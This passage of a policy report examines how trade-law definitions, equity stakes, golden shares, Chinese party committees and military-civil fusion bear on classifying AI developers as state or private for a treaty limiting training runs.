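Two newer trade agreements, the CPTPP and the USMCA, define a state-owned enterprise without referring to governmental authority. An enterprise needs to meet only one of the criteria in each definition. The CPTPP, whose members are mostly around the Pacific, kept most of the text of the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the definition is in Article 17.1 of Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. Matsushita and Lim conclude in *Taming Leviathan as Merchant* that the provisions that CPTPP members suspended do not substantially affect the chapter on state-owned enterprises. The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has its definition in Article 22.1, which the International Trade Administration published in *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2023).

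| Criterion | CPTPP | USMCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share capital | The state directly owns more than 50 per cent | The state directly or indirectly owns more than 50 per cent |
| Votes | The state controls more than 50 per cent through ownership interests | The same, through direct or indirect ownership interests |
| Board | The state can appoint a majority | The same |
| Minority control | No separate criterion | The state can control the enterprise through any other ownership interest, even a minority one |

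The CPTPP's share-capital criterion counts only shares a government owns directly, so a government that puts its shares in a holding company no longer meets it, although it may still meet the criterion on votes. The USMCA also counts ownership through a chain of state enterprises, provided that at each level those enterprises, alone or together, own or control the next one.

The USMCA's criterion on minority control requires more judgment than the others. A government meets it if its ownership interest lets it determine or direct important matters, such as major investments, new share issues or a merger. The ordinary protections of minority shareholders do not count. The parties must consider all the relevant legal and factual elements case by case, so they could argue over much the same evidence as in a WTO dispute.

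Gantz, quoted in Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses*, prefers the USMCA's "bright-line rules" to the vagueness of the subsidies agreement. He argues that the Appellate Body's reading of "public body" has put many heavily subsidised companies beyond the subsidy rules even though governments effectively control them. That is a fair criticism of the NMDC ruling. But the USMCA's fourth criterion, which would catch the best-disguised cases, is not a bright line like the other three.

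Both definitions also require the enterprise to be "principally engaged in commercial activities", meaning that it aims to make a profit. A military laboratory that sells nothing would therefore not be a state-owned enterprise, even if the state owned all of it. This exclusion did not matter to trade negotiators, who were worried about unfair competition in markets. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to drop the condition or deal with such laboratories separately, because these laboratories are the developers that most clearly belong to the state.

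### Two developers under the same definitions

Two hypothetical companies illustrate where the two trade agreements differ on whether an enterprise belongs to the state. Neither agreement binds both China and the United States, so this comparison uses only their definitions.

The first company is a Chinese AI developer that sells its models for profit. Two companies wholly owned by the central government together hold 54 per cent of its shares. The founders hold the rest, but their shares carry extra votes, which give them 70 per cent of all votes and the power to choose most of the board. The second is an American technology company in which the US government directly holds 10 per cent of the shares. The government has no seat on the board and has promised to vote as the board recommends.

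| Test | Chinese developer | American company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce's majority-ownership rule | Public | Private |
| WTO test of governmental authority | Unclear without evidence beyond the shares | Private |
| Ability to control, from the 2019 separate opinion | Public if the state has some other means of control | Probably private |
| CPTPP definition | Not state-owned | Not state-owned |
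| USMCA definition | Probably state-owned | Not state-owned |

The Chinese developer falls outside the CPTPP definition because the state holds its shares indirectly and has neither most of the votes nor the power to appoint most of the directors. The USMCA definition probably covers it because indirect shares count. Under the WTO test, the shareholding would be only one piece of evidence. An investigator would have a much better case that the company belongs to the state if a law required it to develop models under state industrial policy, or if officials chose its chief executive in practice. Without such evidence, the company would probably count as private.

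The American company is easy to classify under the current terms of the government's stake. If the 10 per cent stake came with the right to decide on major investments and mergers, the company could become state-owned under the USMCA but not under the CPTPP. If the government could only block such decisions, its power would be harder to classify, because the company could call it a minority shareholder's protection.

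The definitions also differ in how they treat influence that does not come from owning shares. The Communist Party's influence over the choice of bank executives helped Commerce's case in DS379. Under the USMCA's criterion on minority control, that influence would count only if it came through an ownership interest. A party official who could persuade an AI developer's founders to cancel a training run, but held no shares and appointed no directors, would not make the developer state-owned under either trade agreement.

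Neither agreement would count the ministry's 40 per cent payment in the running example as state ownership, because the money pays for a training run and not for shares. Even if the ministry paid the entire bill, the company would still not be a state-owned enterprise. Under the WTO test, the payment and the classified data would suggest a close relationship with the government, but they would not show that the company had governmental authority.

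### Easy rules and slow judgments

Company registers, charters and shareholder agreements record shares, votes and appointment rights, so an inspector with access to those documents could often apply a numerical threshold in days. The CPTPP makes this easier by requiring members to list their state-owned enterprises. The OECD considers such lists particularly useful where complex ownership structures hide how much a government owns, although they omit any enterprise that the definition doesn't cover. An AI agreement could require a similar list of developers, which would let other governments object before a training run began.

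An ownership threshold has the same disadvantage as a majority-payer rule, because a small transaction can change whether a developer counts as state-owned. Under a 50 per cent rule, a government that owns 51 per cent of a developer can make it private by selling two per cent. A developer can also issue shares with extra votes, or a government can put a holding company between itself and the developer, as in the invented Chinese case.

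Transferring shares is less likely to change the result of the WTO test, but the test is slow to apply. India requested consultations over its steel in April 2012 and received the appeal ruling in December 2014, according to a timeline from METI, Japan's trade ministry. The two governments then agreed to give the United States 15 months to comply. DS437 lasted from 2012 to 2019. The disputes covered many other points of subsidy law, so the definition of a public body did not cause all of the delay. Even so, a developer could train several generations of models in that time.

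An exemption for state programmes would give the WTO test the same weakness as the Articles on State Responsibility, because a government could pass a law expressly giving governmental authority to a developer it favoured, which the Appellate Body describes as the straightforward case. An exemption for private firms would bring back the problem that worries the United States, because a government could control a developer while denying that the developer had governmental authority.

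A test of this kind also needs someone to apply it. The terms of the Appellate Body's members expired on 10 December 2019, according to WITA's *WTO's Appellate Body RIP*, and the WTO has not replaced them. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) describes how governments have since appealed panel rulings "into the void", meaning to a tribunal that cannot hear the case. Some WTO members have instead agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

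On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States blocked it (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so one government can keep the seats empty. If an AI agreement relied on a tribunal to decide which developers belonged to the state, its drafters would need a way to appoint the judges over one party's objection.

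## Equity stakes, golden shares and party committees

The American company in the earlier comparison, with a 10 per cent government stake and no official on its board, closely resembles the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, becoming its largest shareholder. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) cites a count of 40 companies with a federal stake by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The US president also holds a special share with veto rights in a steel company. In China, state investors hold similar shares in technology companies, and the Communist Party has organisations inside most large firms.

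A state may use equity stakes, golden shares and party committees to appoint directors, veto decisions, see internal information or direct a training run. Only directing a training run amounts to control over a model's development, and a state rarely gets that power by buying shares.

### What the government can do at Intel

Intel described the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The Department of Commerce holds the shares, which carry votes. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to American investors, Commerce has agreed to cast most of those votes for the board's nominees and proposals and against any the board doesn't recommend.

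Commerce may vote as it likes only when a proposal would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to keep the agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is the broadest, because the government is presumably the best judge of whether that relationship has suffered. Even when an exception applies, Commerce would cast less than a tenth of the votes, and shareholders don't normally vote on operational matters. A government that held a stake in an AI developer on these terms would have no right to hear about a training run in advance, or to order or stop one.

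One part of the deal does discourage Intel from giving up control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) valued the government's existing stake at $42 billion in July 2026, or about $97 a share. At that price, the government could buy $23 billion worth of shares for less than $5 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the cost. A government could attach the same penalty to the sale of an AI developer's data centres, and an inspector who only counted shares and board seats would miss it.

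The government also gave up some of its power over Intel when it became a shareholder. It had already promised the company most of the money as conditional grants, and as part of the deal Commerce agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under its grant agreement as discharged. Roytburg reports that Intel was also released from terms in an earlier $2.2 billion grant that let the government reclaim money or share in profits. A rule based on shareholding would therefore have classed Intel as closer to the state just as the government's contractual control over the company weakened.

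Intel warned investors that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that the government's shareholding, combined with its power over laws and regulations, could limit future deals. The government's promise to vote with the board restricts it only as a shareholder and leaves its regulatory powers unchanged.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share is a small or nominal holding that carries special rights. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. Nippon Steel owns all of US Steel. Plotinsky, a lawyer interviewed by S&P Global, understood that the golden share would involve no equity and would "just be the hook to get the director".

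The share in US Steel gives its holder the right to appoint one director and to veto certain decisions. The Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) lists them: cutting promised investment, changing the company's name or headquarters, closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, buying American competitors, and some decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies. The company's charter, quoted in The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, makes anything US Steel does without the required consent "null and void".

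The government used this power within three months. In September 2025 US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would cease in November, although it planned to keep paying them. Fortune (2025) reports that the administration halted the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of it. According to a White House statement in Transport Topics, Lutnick only had to deliver the message that President Trump would use the golden share.

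A veto normally lets its holder stop something, but a veto over closing a plant keeps the plant running, which comes close to an order. A similar share in an AI developer might require the company to get the government's consent before cancelling a training run, dismissing a research team or moving its chips abroad. Officials could then keep a project going against the managers' wishes, but they couldn't choose the training data or the size of the model unless the vetoes covered those decisions too. Under the law of attribution, the decision to continue might count as the state's while the rest of the company's work remained private.

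The share also shows how uninformative formal labels can be. The companies had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director. In November 2025, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) named David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the director and gave the veto powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department. Their roles end when they leave government, unless the president decides otherwise.

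Even who holds the golden share is open to argument. The charter requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump, by name, while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House told Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president. The charter is public, but the companies had not published the full security agreement when the deal closed. A foreign inspector could learn that the government had a veto but might not learn everything the companies had promised the government.

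### Proposals for federal stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The idea came partly from OpenAI. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), White House officials had discussed it with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under Altman's plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which could pay dividends to American households. Semafor compares the plan to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a share of the state's oil wealth.

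In July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had held preliminary talks about giving the government a 5 per cent stake. OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. At that point the government had a proposal from one company and no agreed terms on voting rights, board seats or access to information.

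Those terms would matter much more than the percentage, as OpenAI's ownership shows. Forkast puts the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at about 27 per cent, yet the foundation appoints and removes all the directors. A government with 5 per cent and no special rights would receive money but have almost no say in what OpenAI trained, whereas a golden share could give it considerable influence without an ownership stake.

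Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would take 50 per cent of the voting shares of leading AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as a one-time tax paid in stock. According to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026), Sanders argues that the government could then block harmful decisions. Half the votes would usually be enough to block a shareholder resolution. But the trade treaties' share and vote thresholds for state ownership are more than 50 per cent, so exactly half would fall just short. Whether the developers counted as state-owned would then depend on who appointed their boards, or on the USMCA's vaguer criterion of minority control.

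Opponents regard even small stakes as a step towards state control. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer calls them "soft" nationalisation and argues that officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed. The Intel deal is evidence that this does not always happen, since Commerce gave up most of its freedom to vote. Thierer could reply that Granite City shows how quickly officials use a power once they have it. But that power came from a veto, and the government had bought no part of the company.

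Public ownership also weakens a government's incentive to enforce the ceiling, which a treaty would rely on it to do. A government that shares in a developer's profits loses money when it stops a large training run, even if its stake is passive. Other parties might reasonably ask a government to disclose its holdings for that reason alone, whether or not the developer counts as private.

### Special management shares in China

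Chinese officials call their version of the golden share a special management share. The Communist Party's leadership endorsed trials in state media companies in 2013, and the practice later spread to private internet companies. Typically, a state-backed investor buys about 1 per cent of a subsidiary that holds the company's Chinese licences, and receives rights that a stake of that size would not normally carry.

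Weibo, a social media company listed in New York, says in its annual reports that a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of its subsidiary Beijing Weimeng in 2020. The investor may appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and the subsidiary's future financing. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and a major AI developer, and also appointed one of three directors. ByteDance says that its Chinese news and information apps needed the arrangement to get a licence, and that the investor has no say over the parent company.

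One director out of three can't outvote the others, and a veto over content doesn't cover training. But content and training are harder to separate at an AI company than at a social network, because a chatbot's answers are content, and developers shape them partly by adjusting the model after its main training run. A state director with veto rights like those of Weibo's state director might therefore influence the later adjustments without having any say over the main run.

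If the state investor holds its shares in a subsidiary, an inspector who checks only the parent company's shareholders will miss it, and one who finds it might wrongly conclude that it has a say over models trained in another subsidiary. A company can also change the result of the inspection by moving its research from one subsidiary to the other.

### State funds as investors in Chinese developers

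State investment funds also buy larger, more ordinary stakes in AI developers. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains the GLM series of models, raised more than a billion yuan (about $140 million) from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Soon afterwards it raised another 500 million yuan from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai. The central government also has money for such investments, through a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan that state investors set up in January 2025.

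Cities often invest to attract companies and jobs, so several rival cities may own shares in one developer. A treaty that counted shares would probably add their holdings together, since each city government is an organ of the state. The total might be large even if no single official could direct the votes. Conversely, a fund with a small holding might have a contractual veto over new share issues or a change of business. Investors usually keep such contracts private unless the company lists on a stock exchange.

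### Party committees

A party committee is an organisation of the Communist Party inside a company or institute. The party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and Article 18 of China's Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. By the party's figures, 73 per cent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. A test that treated every company with a party organisation as part of the state would therefore cover most private companies in China.

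The formal powers of party organisations depend on who owns the company. In state-owned enterprises, the party constitution gives them a leading role and the task of discussing and deciding major matters. The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, has them study and discuss major business decisions in companies with state capital. The party secretary often also chairs the board. If such a company planned an expensive training run, its party committee would probably consider the plan before the board did.

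Under the party constitution, party organisations in private companies are to guide and supervise compliance with the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. The constitution gives them no express power over investment or research.

In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), the legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied how listed Chinese companies responded when the party told state-owned enterprises to write its role into their charters. About 90 per cent of the state-owned companies did so between 2015 and 2018, compared with about 6 per cent of the private ones. The private companies that amended their charters mostly chose symbolic wording over provisions that would give the party a say in decisions. On this evidence, a party committee in a private AI company is a weak sign that the party directs the company's training runs.

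Charters do not record informal contact such as telephone calls, though, and Lin and Milhaupt's data end before the government began its campaign against large technology companies in late 2020. The party may also have better ways to influence a private company than through its committee. In *Beyond Ownership*, published in 2015, Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies had belonged to political bodies such as people's congresses. They argued that ownership is a poor guide to control because large private and state-owned companies resemble each other in their subsidies, their closeness to officials and their work for state policy. Membership of a congress doesn't prove that a founder takes orders, but it suggests that an inspector should look at the founder as well as the committee.

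Evidence about who appoints a company's leaders would be more useful than either. Such evidence helped the American case against China's state-owned banks. An official who can replace the head of an AI developer has strong control over its training runs, even if the company's party committee only organises study sessions.

### Control without shares

A state may also have great influence over a developer it owns no part of. The US government held no stake in OpenAI when it delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that OpenAI was discussing a 5 per cent government stake while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many public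 chatbots.

Governments gain similar influence over companies by controlling chip exports. The US government blocked Nvidia from selling its H200 chips to China, then allowed the sales in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to WTOP's *Donald Trump Stocks* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026) criticises both such payments and equity stakes because they give presidents discretion over individual companies. A developer that needs a licence, a government contract or scarce chips may follow an official's wishes more closely than Intel has to follow the wishes of its largest shareholder.

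Dependence of this kind would still be a poor test of state status. Every developer needs permits and electricity, so an exemption for state programmes that covered every dependent company would cover almost every developer. A regulator that delays a model's release also has no part in the earlier decision to train it. Under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the question would be whether the regulator used its power to direct that particular training run.

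The table below applies the three tests from the start of the report to each instrument as a supposed indicator of control over training.

| Instrument | Does it indicate control over training? | Can outsiders check it? | How easily can it change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive stake, as at Intel | No, apart from any financial penalties in the contract | Yes, if the company is listed | By buying or selling shares |
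| Golden share, as at US Steel | Only if the vetoes cover training | Partly; the charter is public | By amending the charter |
| Special management share in China | Weakly; the known vetoes concern content and finance | Partly, through company records | By moving research to another subsidiary |
| Party committee in a private company | Weakly, because most large companies have one | Its existence, but not its influence | Its influence can change without any document |
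| Party committee in a state-owned company | More strongly, for major projects | Its formal role, but rarely its discussions | With the company's ownership or leadership |
| Licences, contracts and chip supply | Only if officials attach conditions to training | Some conditions are public | By a new official decision |

The U.S. government's equity stakes are harder to check than the Intel filing suggests. Roytburg counted about $26.7 billion in 30 deals across at least four agencies, and found no consolidated public list. The fullest account came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Some of the deals, including nine with quantum computing companies, looked more like outlines than signed agreements. Unlisted companies don't have to publish the kind of filing that revealed Intel's terms, and according to The Fulcrum's *Trump's State Capitalism Marks a Radical Break in U.S. Policy*,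 half of the 28 companies in an earlier count were unlisted. U.S. agencies would have to compile a list before the United States could declare to other parties which AI developers it partly owned.

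## China's military-civil fusion policy

The shareholdings and party organisations described so far tie the Chinese state to individual companies. Military-civil fusion aims more broadly to let the armed forces draw on the whole country's civilian technology, industry and research. If the policy worked completely, a treaty could not separate state developers from private ones in China. Analysts disagree about how fully it works, and the best evidence concerns what the army buys rather than who trains its models.

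### From Deng's arms factories to Xi's national strategy

The policy began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration", which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Deng wanted defence companies to support civilian growth, whereas Xi Jinping wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to run it.

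The government's two main aims are to help technology pass more easily from civilian laboratories to the army and to have civilian firms compete for military contracts that a few state conglomerates used to share among themselves.

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but see no change in the policy's goals. According to Asia Times, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention military-civil fusion, although it calls for stronger "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The previous plan called for coordinated military and civilian development in AI and for shared research facilities. A treaty that defined state developers as those in China's "military-civil fusion programme" would therefore depend on a term that Beijing now uses less often.

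Several institutions carry out the policy. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the central government's enterprises, including the big arms makers. Another agency, SASTIND, coordinates weapons research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees seven defence universities but also regulates telecommunications and internet companies, so almost every large Chinese technology firm deals with it.

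### How work passes between civilian and military hands

The clearest records of military-civil fusion come from procurement. The PLA publishes a request, companies and institutes bid, and the PLA publishes a notice naming the winner. iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a translation system and one for decision-support software. In such a deal, the PLA pays, while the company employs the engineers and usually directs the work. To run the software on a closed network, the PLA also needs to keep a copy of the model's weights. Even small contracts are attractive because a winner may later receive invitation-only work with higher margins than civilian work.

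Civilian and military partners in a joint laboratory can share engineers, data and the direction of the work. Baidu, which develops the Ernie models, agreed in 2018 to set up a laboratory for command-and-control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has research agreements with the state's aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua University has agreements with two missile and space groups. An inspector would have to read the partners' agreement, and probably interview staff, to find out who directed a training run in such a laboratory.

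Defence-linked universities employ researchers who work on military projects, and they often direct that work themselves. The best known are the seven under MIIT, nicknamed the Seven Sons of National Defence, which won 114 of the AI contracts in CSET's data. Northwestern Polytechnical University alone won 33, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. Civilian universities also bid for contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work will help the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 14 were rated medium or low risk and eight were missing from its database. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

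With state funds and subsidies, the government pays, often without giving the army any say. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It later sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues consider this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

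Tengden also shows how knowledge moves with staff. Its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and had helped design two fighter jets there. Contracts and share registers do not record this kind of transfer. Personal ties can also remain after a company is sold. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives.

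Shared standards make the other transfers easier, though they don't move any of the six roles by themselves. China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, promotes using suitable civilian standards in the armed forces and converting military standards to civilian use. If the army and a company label their data the same way, the company can add military data to a training run with little extra work, and the army can more easily use the finished model.

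These channels mostly affect who pays and who employs the engineers. None of these examples is evidence that the PLA has directed a company's large training run, which would matter much more for a treaty.

### What the army's public AI contracts show

McFaul and colleagues built the largest public dataset on the subject. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a subset by hand. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won contracts. The study focuses on the 338 that won at least two, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's where the subsidiary named its parent.

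The study sorts these suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

| | State-owned enterprises | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers with at least two contracts | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | About 410 (estimated from the averages) | 423 | 764 |
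| Disclosed value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average disclosed value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Share of recorded bids that won | 63 per cent | 61 per cent | 61 per cent |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72 per cent of the repeat suppliers. They won nearly half of the contracts awarded to repeat suppliers but only about a quarter of the disclosed value. Two-thirds of these vendors were less than about fifteen years old. The old defence establishment still led. CETC won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence-linked research institutions.

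The similar success rates suggest that state-owned enterprises face real competition for this kind of work. But the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so the true rates are probably lower and may differ more between the groups. The PLA also decides which contracts to advertise, so private firms could do well in public tenders for simulators and small drones and still have little chance of winning a major weapons contract.

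Public notices leave out classified purchases, which may well include the most sensitive AI work. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and some from early 2023 are missing. McFaul and colleagues rely on what companies publish about themselves to identify nontraditional vendors, and they expect many of these firms to have indirect or informal links to the state. They count JOUAV, a drone maker with 12 contracts, as a nontraditional vendor, but the US Department of Defense considers it directly affiliated with the PLA.

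The larger problem for a treaty on training is that the study measures purchases. Its definition of AI-related work includes drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. The notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, roughly the cost of the chips alone for the single training run in the running example. A company that receives $170,000 is probably adapting existing technology for the PLA, and is certainly not training a frontier model with the money. The dataset is good evidence that many civilian firms work for the PLA, but it provides very little evidence about who trains the PLA's largest models.

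A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, supports the same conclusion. It examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years and found that the PLA wanted AI in every domain of warfare, for tasks such as combining sensor data and advising commanders. The Decoder reports that many requests set short deadlines, and that the researchers conclude the army is experimenting with the technology available now. An army that works this way benefits from civilian models that developers have already trained, and it may not need to take part in the training.

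### How the United States decides which Chinese firms are military

The United States has tried to distinguish Chinese military companies from civilian ones since 1998, when Congress first asked the Department of Defense for a list of the military ones. The current list is named after Section 1260H of a defence law passed in 2021. It covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and sell goods or services.

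A company can qualify in two ways. The first is through a link to the PLA, the security services, SASAC, MIIT or SASTIND, such as being owned or controlled by one of them or acting on its behalf. The second is as a "military-civil fusion contributor", for example by knowingly receiving state help connected with military industrial planning or by being in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. In December 2024 Congress widened the first route to include companies "affiliated with" one of the named bodies, and defined affiliation as a "close formal or informal association".

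On 8 June 2026 the department added 65 entities to its 1260H list, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Tencent had been added in 2025. The United States therefore now officially regards three of China's most prominent AI developers as helping the Chinese military, as Fortune (2026) notes, although none of the three is state-owned.

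The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives brief public reasons for designating Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical, listing each company as "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and also affiliated with MIIT. The entry for BYD alleges similar links and adds that the company resides in, or is affiliated with, a military-civil fusion zone. None of the three entries mentions a military contract, a product or a training run.

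The department may have stronger evidence that it keeps secret. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had provided customer data and AI services to the PLA. Alibaba rejected the allegations. If they are true, they would be far better evidence of military work than a link to a ministry that regulates the whole industry, but the department's published reasons don't include them.

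Alibaba told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that it was neither a military company nor part of any fusion strategy (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). BYD also rejected its listing, and Baidu called the accusations "entirely baseless", according to SpaceWar. Being listed has limited consequences. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on buying many of their products through other suppliers begins a year later.

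Alibaba sued in June. In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not refuse Pentagon contracts to companies merely because their lobbyists also worked for Alibaba, as *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports. The ruling helps Alibaba argue its case in Washington, but the judge did not decide whether Alibaba is a military company. Three August rulings on other listed companies are more informative about the classification.

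In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the drug-research company WuXi AppTec won a temporary order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia against its listing as a Chinese military company. The department had found that a fund linked to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. The judge pointed out that officials had misread their source, which showed that WuXi's shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund. By WuXi's own estimate, the fund had owned about 0.001 per cent of the company. The department had also relied on drug studies at hospitals linked to defence-supervised universities, in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory. The judge noted that the University of Michigan had a more direct role in one such study, so the same logic would make the university a Chinese military company.

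The drone maker DJI had a mixed result a week later. China's planning agency had recognised it as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted this as sufficient evidence that DJI received help through the military planning system. DJI had objected that Volkswagen and Nissan held the same status, but the court found no evidence of this in the record. The law also requires a fusion contributor to contribute to China's defence industry, and the department had blacked out its entire explanation on that point. The appeals court held that the lower court was wrong to find enough support for this in the unclassified record, and sent the case back for further proceedings.

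Four days later, Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won its appeal because the department had not shown it the unclassified evidence or let it reply before listing it. The department argued that a company with advance notice might create new entities, conceal its ownership or otherwise hide its ties to the state. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) replied that officials had not explained why a publicly traded company already on the list would do so. The court did not rule on whether Hesai is a military company.

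American courts usually defer to the government on national security, so the WuXi ruling is a serious criticism of the department's work, though it doesn't show that the other listings are wrong. The list would still be a poor model for a treaty. Its definition of affiliation is loose enough to cover most large Chinese technology companies, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence that might separate the real military suppliers from the rest.

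Relations between Washington and Beijing may also have affected which companies were listed. The department published a similar version in February 2026 and withdrew it about an hour later without giving a reason. That version had apparently removed two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which were back on the list in June. Asia Times attributes the withdrawal to concerns about diplomatic timing.

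### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Some American officials believe that Chinese companies cannot withhold technology from the military. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, said that Chinese law required companies and researchers to share technology with the military. On this view, Alibaba's private shareholders and commercial customers hardly matter, because the Communist Party could demand its models at any time. China's intelligence and mobilisation laws give this argument some support. After the June listings, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, urged American businesses to stop dealing with the listed companies.

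In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that foreign governments judge a technology partly by the political system around it. The more a state can direct its companies, and the more its civilian and military industries overlap, the harder it is for outsiders to tell peaceful uses from military ones. The United States had long allowed exports to civilian but not military users in China, and Kot traces how it moved towards restricting advanced technology for the whole country. Kot admits that a single case study can exaggerate the contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism.

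Sceptics reply that a national strategy can be evidence of an unsolved problem. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often treated Beijing's ambitions as achievements. The CSET study supports part of this argument, finding that newer firms still face high barriers, that the state protects its own arms makers from competition for major weapons, and that past procurement reforms had mixed success. McFaul and colleagues also could not tell whether the policy had caused private firms to win more contracts. Those firms may simply have developed products the army wanted while China's whole technology industry was growing quickly.

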